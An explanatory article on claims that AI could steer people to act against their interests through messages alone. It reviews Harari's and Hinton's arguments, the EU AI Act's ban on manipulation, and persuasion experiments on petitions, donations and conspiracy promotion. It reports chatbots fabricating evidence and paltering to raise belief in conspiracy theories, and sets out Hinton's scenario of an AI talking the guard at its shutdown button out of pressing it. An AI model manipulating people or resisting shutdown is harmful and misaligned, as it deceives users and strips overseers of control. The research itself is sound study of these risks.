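# Getting people to act against their interests through AI messages instead of force: the case for and against

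## The claim that AI can control people by messages instead of force

Control by messages is the idea that an artificial intelligence (AI) system, or a person using one, could direct what people do by communicating with them, without robots, weapons or any physical control over them. The messages can be text, speech, images or video. The idea drew wide attention after 2022, when millions of people began to talk with chatbots that run on large language models, programs that learn to write fluently from enormous collections of text. Its supporters include a best-selling historian and a Nobel laureate in physics. Critics answer that people are hard to persuade, that a changed opinion seldom leads anyone to make a sacrifice, and that people can still decline to act on a message.

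An induced act is something a person does because of a message rather than physical force. Most are ordinary, such as ordering noodles because a chatbot recommended them. The dispute is about extreme acts, such as handing over one's savings, sabotaging a workplace or shooting a stranger. The message that leads to such an act might be an argument, a lie, a plea from a trusted companion, an order, an offer of money or a threat.

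### Harari's argument

The popular form of the claim comes from Yuval Noah Harari, the Israeli historian who wrote *Sapiens*. In his talk *AI And The Future Of Humanity* (2023), Harari says science fiction usually assumes that a machine must be conscious and able to move around the physical world as well as a person before it can be dangerous. He thought AI was far from meeting either condition but could be dangerous without them. Prophets, poets and politicians have used words to influence people for thousands of years. A machine that masters words can do the same without brain chips or killer robots, he argued, because "it can get humans to pull the trigger". He repeated the argument in nearly the same words in his book *Nexus* (2024), in a passage quoted in the Taipei Times review (2024).

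Harari's main reason is that human institutions run on language. Laws, money, holy books and nations exist because people tell and believe stories about them, so a machine that handles language better than the average person gains access to all of them. Users also gain nothing by trying to change a bot's political opinions, while the bot collects more information about them with every exchange and can adjust its messages to fit. People may come to rely on a single AI adviser for their news, shopping and searches. Harari told Noema in *AI Will Take Over Human Systems From Within* that fiction also takes less work to produce than truth, since nobody needs Latin or archaeology to invent a history of Rome, as they would to write an accurate one.

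Harari relies most on the argument that AI can become intimate with people. In 2022 Blake Lemoine, an engineer at Google, announced that LaMDA, a chatbot he was working on, had become sentient, and Google fired him. In *AI has hacked the operating system of human civilization*, a 2023 essay for *The Economist*, Harari wrote that the claim was probably false, but he was interested in Lemoine's willingness to risk his job for it. If a chatbot can get people to risk lucrative jobs, he asked, "what else could it induce them to do?" He was still making the case in an August 2026 interview with the same magazine. According to Infobae's *Yuval Noah Harari advirtió que la IA será cada vez más capaz* (2026), he said AI will be very convincing because it knows a user's personal history and sore points, spends hours a day with them, and commands language.

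Lemoine's case is weaker evidence than Harari suggests. According to Burtell and Woodside's *Artificial Influence* (2023), Google had asked him to check whether LaMDA used discriminatory language, and did not want the program to convince him of anything. He came to a belief and apparently acted on it out of conscience. The episode is decent evidence that a chatbot can lead an intelligent adult to act against his own interests. But this influence falls short of control, because nobody directed it toward that act or benefited from the result.

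Geoffrey Hinton, who shared a Nobel Prize for his work on neural networks, has made very similar statements. In May 2023, he told a conference that machines much smarter than people would be very good at manipulating them, and that even systems unable to pull levers "can certainly get us to pull levers" (Brown, *Why neural net pioneer Geoffrey Hinton is sounding the alarm on AI*). In One Decision's podcast *The AI Threat No One Knows How to Stop* (2025), he went further, saying that a superintelligent AI could wipe out humanity "just by talking to us". Both times, his example was the January 2021 attack on the US Capitol, which he said Donald Trump brought about without going there.

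Trump is an odd example for Hinton to choose. He was the sitting president and spoke in person to a crowd of long-standing followers, and Congress still certified the election result before the next morning. Hinton's case rests on extrapolation. In 2025 he judged AI systems to be about as persuasive as a person, and he expects them to become much more persuasive.

### The argument in steps

Neither man sets the argument out premise by premise. Written out in full, it needs five:

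1. AI systems can produce the messages that the job requires.
2. The messages reach people, who pay attention to them.
3. The messages change what those people believe or what they want.
4. People then act on the change, even where the act is costly or does serious harm.
5. Enough such acts, of the right kind, amount to control.

Critics spend the least effort on the first premise, since chatbots can plainly write a plea, a lie or a threat. A company can train its model to refuse, but a determined user can look for a model without that training.

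The premise about reach (premise 2) is weaker than it looks, because every message competes with all the others. Harari himself expects AIs to fight each other for people's affections, and if five rival systems are trying to win over the same person, it isn't obvious that any of them controls that person.

Critics who argue that people are hard to persuade reject premise 3, the change of belief or motive. Those who argue that opinions seldom lead to costly acts, or that people can refuse, reject premise 4. Burtell and Woodside share much of Harari's worry but partly concede both points. They cite 1950s research by Carl Hovland and his colleagues, which suggests that persuasion depends partly on whether the audience trusts the communicator, and that a person may seem persuaded without any lasting change in behaviour.

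The step from many acts to control (premise 5) faces a separate difficulty because ideas can have effects that the people spreading them didn't intend. Burtell and Woodside give the example of Upton Sinclair, who wrote *The Jungle* to win Americans over to socialism but got them food safety standards instead. A would-be controller must get many people to act and also ensure that their acts together produce the intended result, while police officers, rivals and relatives react to them.

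The strength of these objections depends on the kind of message. A courier needs no new convictions to deliver a parcel if he thinks it contains books, or if he knows it doesn't but is paid to deliver it. Payment and lies about a task's purpose require very little persuasion, so evidence that people cling to their political opinions doesn't rule them out. Harari recently described a case that involves hardly any persuasion. He told *The Economist* that in war people still pull the trigger but AI increasingly selects the targets, as reported in Antena 3's *Autorul „Sapiens” crede că AI va primi controlul sistemului financiar mondial*. An officer who approves a target because he has no time to check it is acting on a message, and he may not have changed his mind about anything.

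### Some person, a chosen person, a population

"AI can get people to do terrible things" has at least three meanings, and both believers and scoffers tend to run them together.

The claim can mean that at least one person will do a terrible thing because of a message. This is the easiest version to defend, since a sender with a huge audience needs only one person to act. Lemoine's case supports a mild form of this version, because LaMDA's messages had to influence only him.

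The claim can mean that an AI system could persuade one particular person. When interviewers ask Hinton why people could not simply switch a dangerous AI off, he answers that it would talk to whoever was in charge of the big red button and persuade them that pressing it would have terrible consequences. The plan would fail if that person was not persuaded, because the system could not choose someone more gullible instead.

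The claim can also mean that someone could govern a population through AI messages instead of force. Harari often implies this, as when he warns that a curtain of illusions could descend over the whole of humankind. Governing requires ordinary compliance from most people on most days, including people who dislike the government and talk to one another about it, so a supply of dramatic acts is not enough.

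Evidence for one of these conclusions is poor evidence for the next. Even many cases of lonely users following a chatbot's advice would not show whether an AI could persuade the guard at the button. A system that could persuade any guard might still be unable to run a country.

### Who is doing the controlling

Harari moves between two threats, AI itself and the people who control it. In the 2023 talk, the winners are "AI, or the people and companies that control the new AI oracles", as if it made little difference which. By the time of *Nexus*, he focuses on AI itself. *Yuval Noah Harari Exposes Power and AI Nexus*, an India Today NE article, quotes a passage saying that a knife or a bomb does not decide whom to kill, whereas AI "isn't a tool—it's an agent". Harari counts even the Facebook algorithms that promoted anti-Rohingya propaganda in Myanmar as agents. At the World Economic Forum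 in Davos in January 2026, according to Nasha Niva, he called AI a knife that can decide for itself whether to cut salad or commit murder.

Emily M. Bender, a linguist at the University of Washington, said in a comment that appears in Dir.bg's *Ювал Ноа Харари* that this way of talking sounds to her like an attempt to obscure what the people and corporations who build and deploy these systems are doing. Her objection is about who is responsible, and she has a point, because a company that designed the product and profits from it could deflect blame by saying "the AI manipulated him." It doesn't refute the five premises, since a swindler with a chatbot could satisfy all of them.

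Manipulation by people using AI is a nearer prospect than manipulation by an AI pursuing its own ends. Burtell and Woodside expect persuasive power to shift towards whoever has AI expertise, personal data and money, though money alone might be enough if companies began selling persuasion as a service. An AI pursuing its own ends would need everything a human swindler needs, plus aims that differ from its owners' and enough freedom from supervision to act on them. Hinton gives a reason to expect such aims. He thinks someone will sooner or later give these systems the ability to create their own subgoals, and gaining more control is a useful subgoal for almost any purpose. Experiments on how easily people change their minds cannot confirm this forecast, because it is about how AI systems will behave.

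In the existing experiments, researchers give the model its goal. In *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation*, Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues (2026) at Google DeepMind gave a language model a covert goal in its conversations with volunteers. In one condition they told the model to use particular manipulative techniques. In another they let it choose its technique but told it not to deceive or invent misinformation. Such a study can show what a person could do with the model and what a model with its own goals might be able to do, but it can't show that any model has such goals.

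### Force, coercion, persuasion, manipulation, deception

Suppose a landlord wants a tenant to leave a flat.

A landlord who wants a tenant to leave can use force, coercion or persuasion. Force means physical violence or restraint, such as carrying the tenant down the stairs. Coercion means making someone comply by threatening to leave them worse off if they refuse, as when the landlord says he will cut off the heating in January unless the tenant goes. Persuasion is a broad word for any attempt to change beliefs or behaviour by communication. If the landlord shows the tenant a listing for a cheaper flat nearer to work and leaves him to look into it, that is rational persuasion, because it works by reasons and evidence the tenant can examine.

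Manipulation bypasses or impairs a person's reasoning. For example, the landlord waits until the week of the tenant's divorce, calls late at night, dwells on how empty the rooms must feel and demands an answer by morning. Everything he says may be true. Deception means deliberately causing a false belief, as when the landlord says the council has condemned the building, knowing it has not.

A landlord who wants a tenant out needs physical force only to carry him down the stairs. A chatbot could do the rest by text message, including threatening to shut off the boiler, so "by messages instead of force" does not mean "by consent". But a threat usually depends on something outside the conversation. The landlord has to be able to reach the boiler, or the tenant has to believe that he can.

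Writers draw the boundaries between persuasion, manipulation and coercion in different places, which makes their reported results hard to interpret. Akbulut and colleagues treat manipulation as a harmful kind of persuasion and deception as a kind of manipulation, but they keep coercion separate because it restricts a person's choices. The legal researcher Théo Antunes, whose scheme appears in PPC Land's *EU clarifies boundary between influence and manipulation under AI Act*, lists five forms of AI influence and reserves "persuasion" for logical reasoning, the only form he regards favourably. A headline about "persuasive AI" could therefore refer to good arguments, manipulative tactics or both. Akbulut and colleagues named their main outcome "persuasive efficacy" with this in mind, because it measures whether people changed without separating the effects of fair and manipulative arguments.

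### What counts as against one's interests

An act is against a person's interests if it leaves them worse off by their own standards, or if they would reject it once they knew the relevant facts and reasoned clearly. The two tests can give different results. Lemoine lost his job, but he may have done right by his own standards because he thought he was protecting someone, so by the first test his act was perhaps not against his interests. By the second test it was, because he would presumably have kept quiet if he had been convinced that LaMDA felt nothing.

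Suppose the tenant believes the landlord's lie about the condemned building, moves out, and finds that he prefers the new flat. The landlord has wronged him but left him no worse off. In Akbulut and colleagues' terms, manipulation always involves process harm, because it undermines a person's ability to deliberate, but it causes outcome harm only if it succeeds and the resulting change is bad for the person. In their experiments, how often the model used manipulative techniques did not consistently predict how much people changed, so neither kind of harm is a reliable sign of the other.

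Getting someone to harm other people is different from getting him to harm himself. The man who pulls Harari's trigger may not be acting against his interests. He may hate the victim or want the money, and he may never regret it, whatever his share of the blame. A message that gets someone to ruin himself has to overcome his concern for himself or disguise what is at stake, while one that gets him to hurt a stranger has to overcome his fear of prison and his scruples, and some people have few scruples. Findings about one kind of harm therefore do not carry over to the other, and induced acts could endanger a society even if everyone who committed them was satisfied.

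The EU Artificial Intelligence Act covers harm both to the person manipulated and to others. Article 5 bans AI systems that use subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques with the aim or effect of materially distorting people's behaviour by appreciably impairing their ability to make an informed decision. The ban applies only if the distorted behaviour also causes significant harm, or is reasonably likely to. *The EU Commission Guidelines on Prohibited AI Practices*, a summary by the law firm Arthur Cox, lists the possible victims as "that person, another person, or a group of persons". A chatbot that used such techniques to talk its user into shooting a neighbour could therefore fall under Article 5 even if the user had no complaints. According to the same summary, the European Commission's guidelines include physical, psychological, financial and economic harm, and regulators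 should consider how severe, widespread and reversible the harm is and how vulnerable the people affected are.

*Prohibited practices*, from Germany's regulator, the Bundesnetzagentur, stresses that the ban's conditions are cumulative, so a practice that lacks any one of them is not banned. It describes the purpose as preventing AI systems from reducing individuals to "mere tools for achieving certain ends", which is close to Harari's worry. The Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under the EU AI Act* says a company cannot avoid the ban by claiming that it did not intend to manipulate anyone.

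The threshold of significant harm does leave a gap. If the landlord handed his late-night calls to a chatbot and the tenant moved somewhere just as good, the technique would be manipulative but probably lawful under this clause. Akbulut and colleagues count such attempts as harmful whether or not they work. They also had to measure something milder than the law describes, because it would be unethical to cause volunteers serious harm. Their participants rated their beliefs from 0 to 100 before and after the conversation, then decided whether to commit in principle and whether to commit money.

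## Changing beliefs in conversation

Most research on whether chatbots can change minds relies on before-and-after ratings like those in Akbulut and colleagues' study. This research tests the third of the five premises, that messages change what people believe or want. The evidence for that premise is now fairly strong for political opinions.

### How a persuasion experiment works

Suppose researchers want to know whether a chatbot can persuade people to support a tax on flights. They pay a few thousand people to rate their agreement with the tax from 0 to 100. A computer then randomly assigns each person to one of two groups. One group chats with a bot instructed to argue for the tax, and the other, the control group, chats with a bot about something unrelated. Everyone then rates the tax again. If the first group's average rating is now 64 and the control group's is 51, the attitude effect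 is 13 percentage points (pp).

The control group is needed because ratings change even without persuasion. People think harder the second time they see a question, or drag the slider carelessly. Subtracting one group's average from the other's removes the effects they share.

An effect of 13 pp is the average change in people's positions, not the share of people who changed sides. Everyone might have moved by 13 points, or a quarter might have moved by 52 while the rest stayed put. Someone who goes from 20 to 33 still opposes the tax.

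### AI against expert humans

Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026), in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, used this design to compare chatbots with human persuaders. Participants discussed one of ten British policy proposals by text, without being told whether their partner was a human or an AI. The AI partners were leading commercial models such as Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4. The human partners were randomly selected ordinary people, winners of a four-round online persuasion tournament, world championship debaters, and 19 professional canvassers who had typically held about 10,000 such conversations in their careers.

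The experts had financial incentives and time to prepare. The debaters chose their issues, researched them beforehand and competed for £1,000 bonuses, while the canvassers earned £140 an hour and had the topics a week in advance. The AI still beat the random laypeople by 8.2 percentage points, the tournament winners by 5.6, the debaters by 4.6 and the canvassers by 5.9. (The debaters lost by 6.0 when compared only with the AI conversations in their own study.) In the first two studies, the AI moved opinions by an average of 13.9 points relative to the control group, so the experts moved them roughly half to two-thirds as far.

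Individual talent made little difference. Hackenburg and colleagues estimated that people within the same class of persuader typically differed in persuasiveness by less than a point, and that none of the 318 humans in the first two studies was more persuasive than the AI.

The setting put the humans at a disadvantage. They could not paste in prepared text or type while they waited for a reply. They were also strangers to the people they were trying to persuade, whereas much persuasion happens between people who know and trust each other. A canvasser who is good at reading faces could not see the other person. The results show that AI is better than these experts at arguing by text with strangers, which is a narrower skill than persuasion in general, but is the one a chatbot would use.

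### Volume of claims

In the researchers' second study, debaters were given a coaching tool that let them practise against the AI that had beaten them, review their results and see what it would have written at key moments. They still lost to the AI by 4.1 percentage points.

Slowing the AI down and shortening its messages did close the gap. The ordinary AI wrote messages of 294 words on average and sent them in under a second, while the uncoached debaters had averaged 54 words and 95 seconds. The researchers made a version of the AI that matched the debaters' delay and message length approximately. Models are poor at keeping to a word limit, so each day the researchers reset the target to bring the running average back to the debaters' figure of 51 words. For example, if a model had averaged 60 words over the first half of its conversations, its target for the second half would have been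 42. The slowed AI was 4.2 percentage points less persuasive than the ordinary one, and so about as persuasive as the coached debaters.

The AI's arguments were apparently no better than a well-prepared human's, but it made far more of them. It produced about 37 fact-checkable claims per conversation at full speed and about 12 when slowed down. Across 13 groups of conversations, some with humans and some with AI, the number of claims per conversation accounted for 89% of the variation in how much people changed their minds. After adjusting for the number of claims, the analysts detected no remaining difference between human and AI persuaders.

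Thirteen data points are not many, and slowing a chatbot changes more than the number of claims it makes, but participants' ratings of their partners fit the explanation. When the AI slowed down, their ratings of its arguments and of how much they had learned each fell by about 12 points. Their sense of being understood fell by only 7 points, and they found the slowed AI more human.

The number of accurate claims was a worse predictor, accounting for 75% of the variation. Participants could also barely tell when a partner was making false claims. The share of a partner's claims that were inaccurate barely correlated (0.05, where 1 would be a perfect match) with participants' feeling that the partner had lied or made things up.

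This makes the persuasion hard to classify. Rational persuaders present evidence, and a participant could in principle have examined every claim, but nobody checks 37 claims during a conversation that typically lasts 14 minutes. Hackenburg and colleagues could not tell whether each claim adds a little to the effect, whether a longer list is more likely to include the one argument that convinces a given person, or whether people take a long list as a sign of a strong case. If the last explanation is right, people are responding more to the length of the list than to its contents, which is closer to manipulation.

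### What makes one model more persuasive than another

Much the same group had already found the link with claim density in a larger study in *Science*, *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025). They tested 19 models on 707 political issues in more than 91,000 persuasive conversations with British adults. They randomly assigned each conversation one of eight strategies, which gives better evidence of cause and effect than a correlation across 13 groups. Models told only to be as persuasive as they could moved people by 8.3 percentage points, while models told to concentrate on facts and evidence moved them by 10.6.

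Some of the subtler techniques did worse than the bare instruction, including moral reframing, which presents a policy in terms of the listener's own values, and deep canvassing, which relies on open questions and sympathetic listening. Giving the model information about the person it was talking to added only 0.4 percentage points. Both results fit poorly with the picture of AI as a master psychologist.

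Bigger models were somewhat more persuasive. The researchers estimated that using ten times as much computing power in training would add about 1.6 percentage points. Two versions of OpenAI's GPT-4o of the same size, which differed only in the later training that shapes a model's behaviour, were 3.5 percentage points apart.

An inexpensive technique made small models more persuasive. The researchers trained a second model to predict which of at least a dozen possible replies would be most persuasive, and sent the participant that reply. This raised the effect of a small, freely downloadable Llama model from about 6 percentage points to 9, roughly level with the August 2024 version of GPT-4o. Someone who uses a free model to avoid a company's safeguards therefore doesn't have to settle for a much less persuasive one.

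Greater persuasiveness came with lower accuracy. When the March 2025 version of GPT-4o was told to concentrate on facts, 62% of its claims were rated accurate in fact-checking, compared with 78% under the other instructions. The researchers estimated that a system combining all the most persuasive settings would shift people's views by 15.9 percentage points, and that about 30% of its claims would be inaccurate. But the false claims don't seem to be what persuaded people. When the researchers told one model to make up its information, it made more false claims and was no more persuasive. Accuracy probably fell because a model producing as many claims as possible runs short of true ones.

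Studies differ somewhat on whether conversation makes AI more persuasive. Hackenburg and colleagues found that a 200-word message from GPT-4o moved people by 6.1 pp and a conversation with it by about 3 pp more. *Testing theories of political persuasion using AI* (Argyle, Busby and colleagues, 2025) tested interactive and customised messages on controversial American issues and found neither clearly more persuasive than a generic message. The two results may be compatible, because a 3 pp gap is easy to miss without a very large sample. Even in Hackenburg and colleagues' study, the fixed message had about two-thirds of the conversation's effect, and people were writing persuasive leaflets long before chatbots existed.

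### Candidates and voters

People usually care more about their choice of candidate than about their views on transport policy. In December 2025, Hause Lin and colleagues reported in *Nature* on experiments in which chatbots argued for candidates in national elections in the United States, Canada and Poland. According to Science News' *Chatbots spewing facts, and falsehoods, can sway voters*, brief chats moved potential voters in all three countries towards the candidate they liked less.

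Here too, the chatbots persuaded people mainly through factual claims. A Japanese press notice from Nature Asia (2025) reports that arguments about policy persuaded people more than arguments about the candidates' personal qualities, and that in all three countries the models that supported right-wing candidates made more inaccurate claims. Science Media Centre Spain's *Conversations with AI chatbots can significantly influence the direction of the vote* reports that both the *Nature* and the *Science* teams attributed the chatbots' influence more to the accumulation of factual claims than to psychological manipulation.

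The participants knew that the AI would try to persuade them, as an English notice from Nature Asia (2025) points out, and it is unclear whether the effect would survive in a real campaign. It is worrying that knowing about the attempt did not protect them. But a voter in a real campaign also hears from the other side, and may have a low opinion of whoever sent the bot. *Perceived political bias in large language models reduces persuasive abilities* found that ChatGPT was less able to talk people out of misconceptions about economics when they thought it was politically biased. A party's official chatbot would have this problem from the first message.

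### Conspiracy theories

In all these experiments, the model argued for positions that reasonable people hold. Someone who wanted to control people would often need them to believe things that are false.

Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026), in *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, asked 3,996 Americans to name a conspiracy theory they were unsure about. They kept only people who rated their belief between 25 and 75 on a scale of 0 to 100. An AI model then argued for or against the theory, and in most of the experiments it was allowed to invent evidence. The study had no untreated control group, and relied on earlier work in which people who chatted about something else hardly changed their minds. The table shows the average change in belief, in points on the same scale.

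| Model | Arguing for the theory | Arguing against it |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o with its safeguards removed | +13.6 | −12.1 |
| Standard GPT-4o | +11.9 | −12.9 |
| Standard GPT-4o, told to argue only with accurate claims | +4.6 | −11.0 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | +23.2 | −17.1 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | +16.1 | −25.3 |
| Grok 4 | +20.9 | −18.5 |

The first two rows show that GPT-4o was about as good at spreading a conspiracy theory as at debunking one, and that its ordinary safeguards made almost no difference. The typical conversation took between five and six minutes. One participant's confidence that the government sprays chemicals from aircraft to control behaviour rose from 49% to 99% after GPT-4o supplied fabricated evidence.

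Arguing for the truth did produce large shifts in belief more often than arguing against it. In the first experiment, 16% of people who heard the case against their theory moved by 40 points or more, compared with 7% of those who heard the case for it. Even so, 7% is a lot of people to move that far in five minutes.

Instructing the model to be accurate cut the promotion effect by roughly two-thirds and left the debunking effect about as strong as before. The difference is large, though the researchers had not registered this experiment separately in advance and call it exploratory. The promotion effect shrank partly because the model made no real attempt to promote the theory in about 15% of the conversations, despite its instructions. In those conversations it often ended up arguing against the theory once it began to set out the facts, and belief fell by 14 points.

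When the model did argue for the theory with accurate claims, it kept 64% of its earlier effect. It could still mislead by choosing which truths to tell, a practice known as paltering. For example, a bot arguing that planes spray mind-control chemicals might mention that governments have run secret experiments on the public. Fact-checkers couldn't correct that claim because it is true, but readers might wrongly infer from it that the spraying is real.

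The accuracy rule made a large difference here, although permission to fabricate had not helped the Llama model in the British experiments. The most likely explanation is that both sides of a debate about rail fares can draw on plenty of true evidence, while there is little true evidence for a false theory.

The researchers also tested GPT-5.2 in the same experiment as the last three models in the table. When told to promote the theory, it tried to in only 21% of conversations, mostly argued against it instead, and lowered belief by 14 points. So a developer can build a model that mostly won't promote such a theory when told to, although three competitors in that experiment had not.

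All the participants who had heard a case for a conspiracy theory then learned that the AI might have lied to them, and a new copy of GPT-4o rebutted the false claims in a second conversation. In the first experiment, this lowered belief by 19 points, to nearly 6 points below its level before the first conversation. The participant whose belief in chemical spraying had reached 99% finished at 10%.

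Corrections this effective are reassuring, but they came within minutes and from a source that had the full transcript of the lies, which a swindler would not arrange. The reversal does show that a belief someone acquires in five minutes from one chatbot can disappear just as quickly after a conversation with another, so anyone who wanted to control people this way would have to keep them from hearing corrections.

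In the last experiment, participants also wrote a social media post about their theory before and after the conversation and rated how likely they would be to share it. Debunking cut the share of people who would probably post in favour of the theory by 24 percentage points. When Claude and Grok argued for the theory, they each raised this share by less than 9 points, and neither increase was clearly distinguishable from chance. People believed the theory more but were not much more willing to post in favour of it. Costello and colleagues suggest that participants were being careful about sharing something that might be false. The posts were hypothetical, for ethical reasons, but if people hesitate to post about a belief they acquired ten minutes ago, they will presumably also hesitate to do anything riskier because of it.

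### How far this supports control

These experiments show that a chatbot can move the average opinion of willing listeners by ten points or more in 15 minutes. This is evidence against critics' view that people hardly ever change their minds, but controlling people is harder than shifting their opinions.

Most of the change wears off. Hackenburg and colleagues contacted their participants again in September 2026, and 2,782 people from the three studies of opinion re-rated the policies they had discussed, typically about ten months earlier. Among these people, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 pp immediately after the conversation to 1.9 pp (margin of error 0.4 to 3.3). The human persuaders' effect had fallen from 7.3 pp to 0.4 pp, which is indistinguishable from zero. The researchers had not preregistered this follow-up, and people who answer a survey ten months later may differ from those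 who don't. But the 2025 study also found that the effect faded, with only 36 to 42% of GPT-4o's effect left after one month.

The follow-up also weakens a common objection to such studies, that participants move the slider to please the researchers, because few people would still be doing so ten months later. Participants' beliefs really did change, though most of the change later faded.

How reassuring the fading is depends on the act. A government that wanted loyal citizens would need beliefs that last for years, so it would have to keep talking to them. Nobody has tested whether repeated conversations strengthen the effect or only restore what has faded. A fraudster needs his victim to believe him only until the bank transfer goes through, so for a single act within hours of the conversation, the immediate effect is what matters.

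Hackenburg and colleagues also paid their participants about £12 an hour, or nearly £3 for a typical conversation. Most participants stayed even though they could leave after the second exchange, so the conversations can't have been very tedious. But people who sign up for a survey have already agreed to read what the other side writes, whereas someone trying to control people would first have to get their attention. The AI's advantage over humans held in 45 of the 49 subgroups that the researchers examined, but everyone in those subgroups had volunteered.

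The larger gap is between a policy opinion and a personal interest. A person who moves from 40 to 54 on a question about housing policy keeps his savings, his job and his friends, and will probably never have to act on his new view. He also may not have held his old view firmly.

Beliefs that protect a person's interests are different. Someone who thinks his savings are safe where they are, or that his brother is honest, usually has years of experience behind the belief and a strong reason to check before giving it up. None of these experiments tried to change a belief of that kind, and an ethics committee would be unlikely to approve a serious attempt. In one experiment in the same paper, people gave real money to charity, but each had only £1 to give.

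## From changed beliefs to costly acts

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor think people often overlook self-interest when they interpret tests of persuasive AI. In *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2025), they cite the study *Evaluating Frontier Models for Dangerous Capabilities*. In some of its tests, researchers only asked participants whether they believed a claim after talking to a model. In others, participants could give a £20 bonus to charity, but many people give to charity without being manipulated. Narayanan and Kapoor say such tests do not necessarily show whether AI could persuade anyone to do something dangerous. The researchers who ran the tests had admitted that they were unrealistic, but readers still tend to treat the results as warnings.

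Narayanan and Kapoor also predict that AI will not "meaningfully outperform trained humans" at forecasting events such as elections, or at "persuading people to act against their own self-interest". They think few real-world tasks are like chess, where computers beat people by a wide margin because people are slow. In persuasion and political forecasting, they argue, much of the error is due to chance, and skilled people already do about as well as possible.

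This prediction is narrower than the claim that people are hard to persuade. It could be true even if AI were very good at changing opinions and as good as trained humans at getting people to act against their interests. Some trained humans make a living that way, and an AI as good as a competent swindler would fit the prediction and still be dangerous. Narayanan and Kapoor concede that the prediction needs tightening, because it isn't clear how much allowance to make for minor human weaknesses such as limited patience.

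Since they wrote, researchers have begun to measure what people do after talking to a chatbot as well as what they say.

### Signing a petition

In *Artificial Intelligence Can Persuade People to Take Political Actions*, Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues (2026) had AI models talk to 14,779 British adults about real petitions, on subjects from nuclear disarmament to the welfare of pigs. The researchers told the models to get each person to sign without revealing this aim. A control group chatted with a model about a neutral topic, such as recycling. Conversations lasted seven minutes on average. To sign, people then had to go to a separate website, enter their name and email address, agree to receive emails from the organisation and press a button. The researchers counted only the people who completed every step.

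In the first study, in September 2025, people who had talked to a persuading model were 12.8 percentage points more likely to sign a petition than the control group. In the second, in March 2026, the difference was 19.7 points. Unlike the average shifts in opinion, these are differences in the share of people who acted, so they mean roughly 13 and 20 extra signers for every hundred conversations. The second study used a partly different set of models and petitions, and most of its prompts aimed specifically at getting people to act, so the increase doesn't show that AI became more persuasive in six months. Both effects are large for the field. In the researchers' review of other randomised experiments on petition-signing, they matched or exceeded many of the effects found, including some from face-to-face canvassing, though the experiments differed a great deal.

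Money and effort were harder to get than signatures. In the first study, participants could donate part of a bonus of between 50p and £4 to the organisation behind the petition. The conversation raised the average donation by 8p, or by 12p among people whose bonus was £2 or £4. Participants could also click on a screen up to 100 times to earn the organisation 3p per click. People who had talked to a persuading model made 2.3 more clicks, but this effect was no longer statistically significant when the researchers left out a petition about child poverty. However, the models had been trying to get signatures, not donations or clicks.

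More surprisingly, the versions of the AI that changed minds most did not also collect the most signatures, as would be expected if people signed because the model had changed their minds. The correlation between the two effects was 0.05 across the 15 combinations of model and conversation type in the first study, and 0.18 across the eight persuasive strategies in the second. Neither figure was distinguishable from zero.

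The strategy that changed opinions most was mediocre at getting signatures. When the researchers told models to fill the conversation with facts about the issue, support for the petition rose nearly three times as much as under other prompts in the first study, but no more people signed. In the second study, this strategy ranked last of eight, although it still raised signing by 16.2 points. Asking people to plan when, where and how they would act raised signing by 21.2 points, and leading them through a series of growing commitments raised it by 20.6. Letting the model mix all the techniques raised it most, by 23.7 points.

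The missing correlation is weaker evidence than it seems because it compares versions of the AI, so it cannot show whether the individuals who signed were the ones who had changed their minds. With only 8 or 15 data points, the researchers could easily have missed a moderate link, especially since all eight strategies in the second study had fairly similar effects on signing. The result for the fact-heavy prompt is stronger evidence because it comes from large, randomly assigned groups in both studies.

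Hackenburg and colleagues also found that the effect on opinions came mainly from people who had not supported the petition beforehand, whereas the effect on signing came mainly from people who had. Political scientists call the second effect mobilisation, since the AI was getting people who already agreed with a cause to do something small about it.

This bears on the fourth premise of the case for control, that people act on the change a message makes in them. Many of the signers acted on views they already held. Critics are therefore right that a shift in opinion is a poor guide to behaviour, but someone who wants an act may not need to shift any opinions. Mobilisation is not much use for getting people to ruin themselves, because few already want to. It is more worrying as a way to get them to hurt others, because some people already hate the intended victim and have never acted on it.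 A petition experiment doesn't show that a chatbot could get such a person to attack someone, but it does suggest that researchers who study only changes of mind overlook people who could be moved to act on views they already hold.

### Giving away a pound

Hackenburg and colleagues measured donations directly in the last experiment of their study comparing AI with expert persuaders. They hired 18 canvassers from AppcoUK, a firm that had raised £824,297 for Save the Children from 22,583 donors between 2016 and 2023. Participants talked by text to one of these canvassers, to Claude Opus 4.6 or, in the control group, to a model that discussed something unrelated. They then decided how much of a £1 bonus to give to Save the Children. The researchers instructed Claude to explain, with concrete facts, what individual donations achieve.

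Claude raised donations by 21.3 percentage points of the bonus, or about 21p per person, while the canvassers raised them by 6.6 points. Claude persuaded more people to give than the canvassers did, and those who gave donated more. The models in the earlier petition experiment had raised donations by only 4.9 points. One likely reason for the difference is that Claude asked for money, while those models asked for a signature.

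In September 2026, about four and a half months after the ten-minute conversations, the researchers gave participants another £1 and the same choice. Neither Claude nor the canvassers had any detectable effect on this second decision, so a single conversation that had produced a donation apparently did not create a lasting habit of giving to the charity.

The comparison with the canvassers is impressive, but £1 is a small test of what a fundraiser can do. AppcoUK's real campaigns had collected about £36 per donor from the donors' own money. Participants in the experiment were giving a well-known children's charity part of a bonus that the researchers had only just offered them. Many would presumably have been happy with the decision the next day. Most of these gifts were not against the givers' interests by the usual test, which is whether a person ends up worse off by his own standards.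 The experiment has the same weaknesses as the £20 test that Narayanan and Kapoor criticised, and it involved a twentieth of the money.

### Investing, donating and buying supplements

Participants in Google DeepMind's manipulation study had more selfish reasons to keep their money. Akbulut and colleagues tested Gemini 3 Pro on 10,101 people in Britain, the United States and India, each of whom considered a question about public policy, finance or health. About a third read one-sided cards instead of talking to the model. The study therefore measured the chatbot's effect relative to the cards, and its total effect may be larger.

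After the conversation or the cards, participants could commit money. In the policy task, they could give part or all of a bonus (£3 in Britain) to a campaign group that shared their final opinion. In the health task, they could trade part or all of their bonus for a trial of a food supplement, with a fifth of the bonus buying three days' supply and all of it buying seven. In the finance task, they had already divided an imaginary £1,000 between a safe fund and a risky one. They then received an extra £1, which they could keep or invest in the same mix of funds. The researchers explained at the end that the campaign groups, supplements and funds were fictitious.

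The table shows the share of people who committed money, worked out from the researchers' counts for the three countries together.

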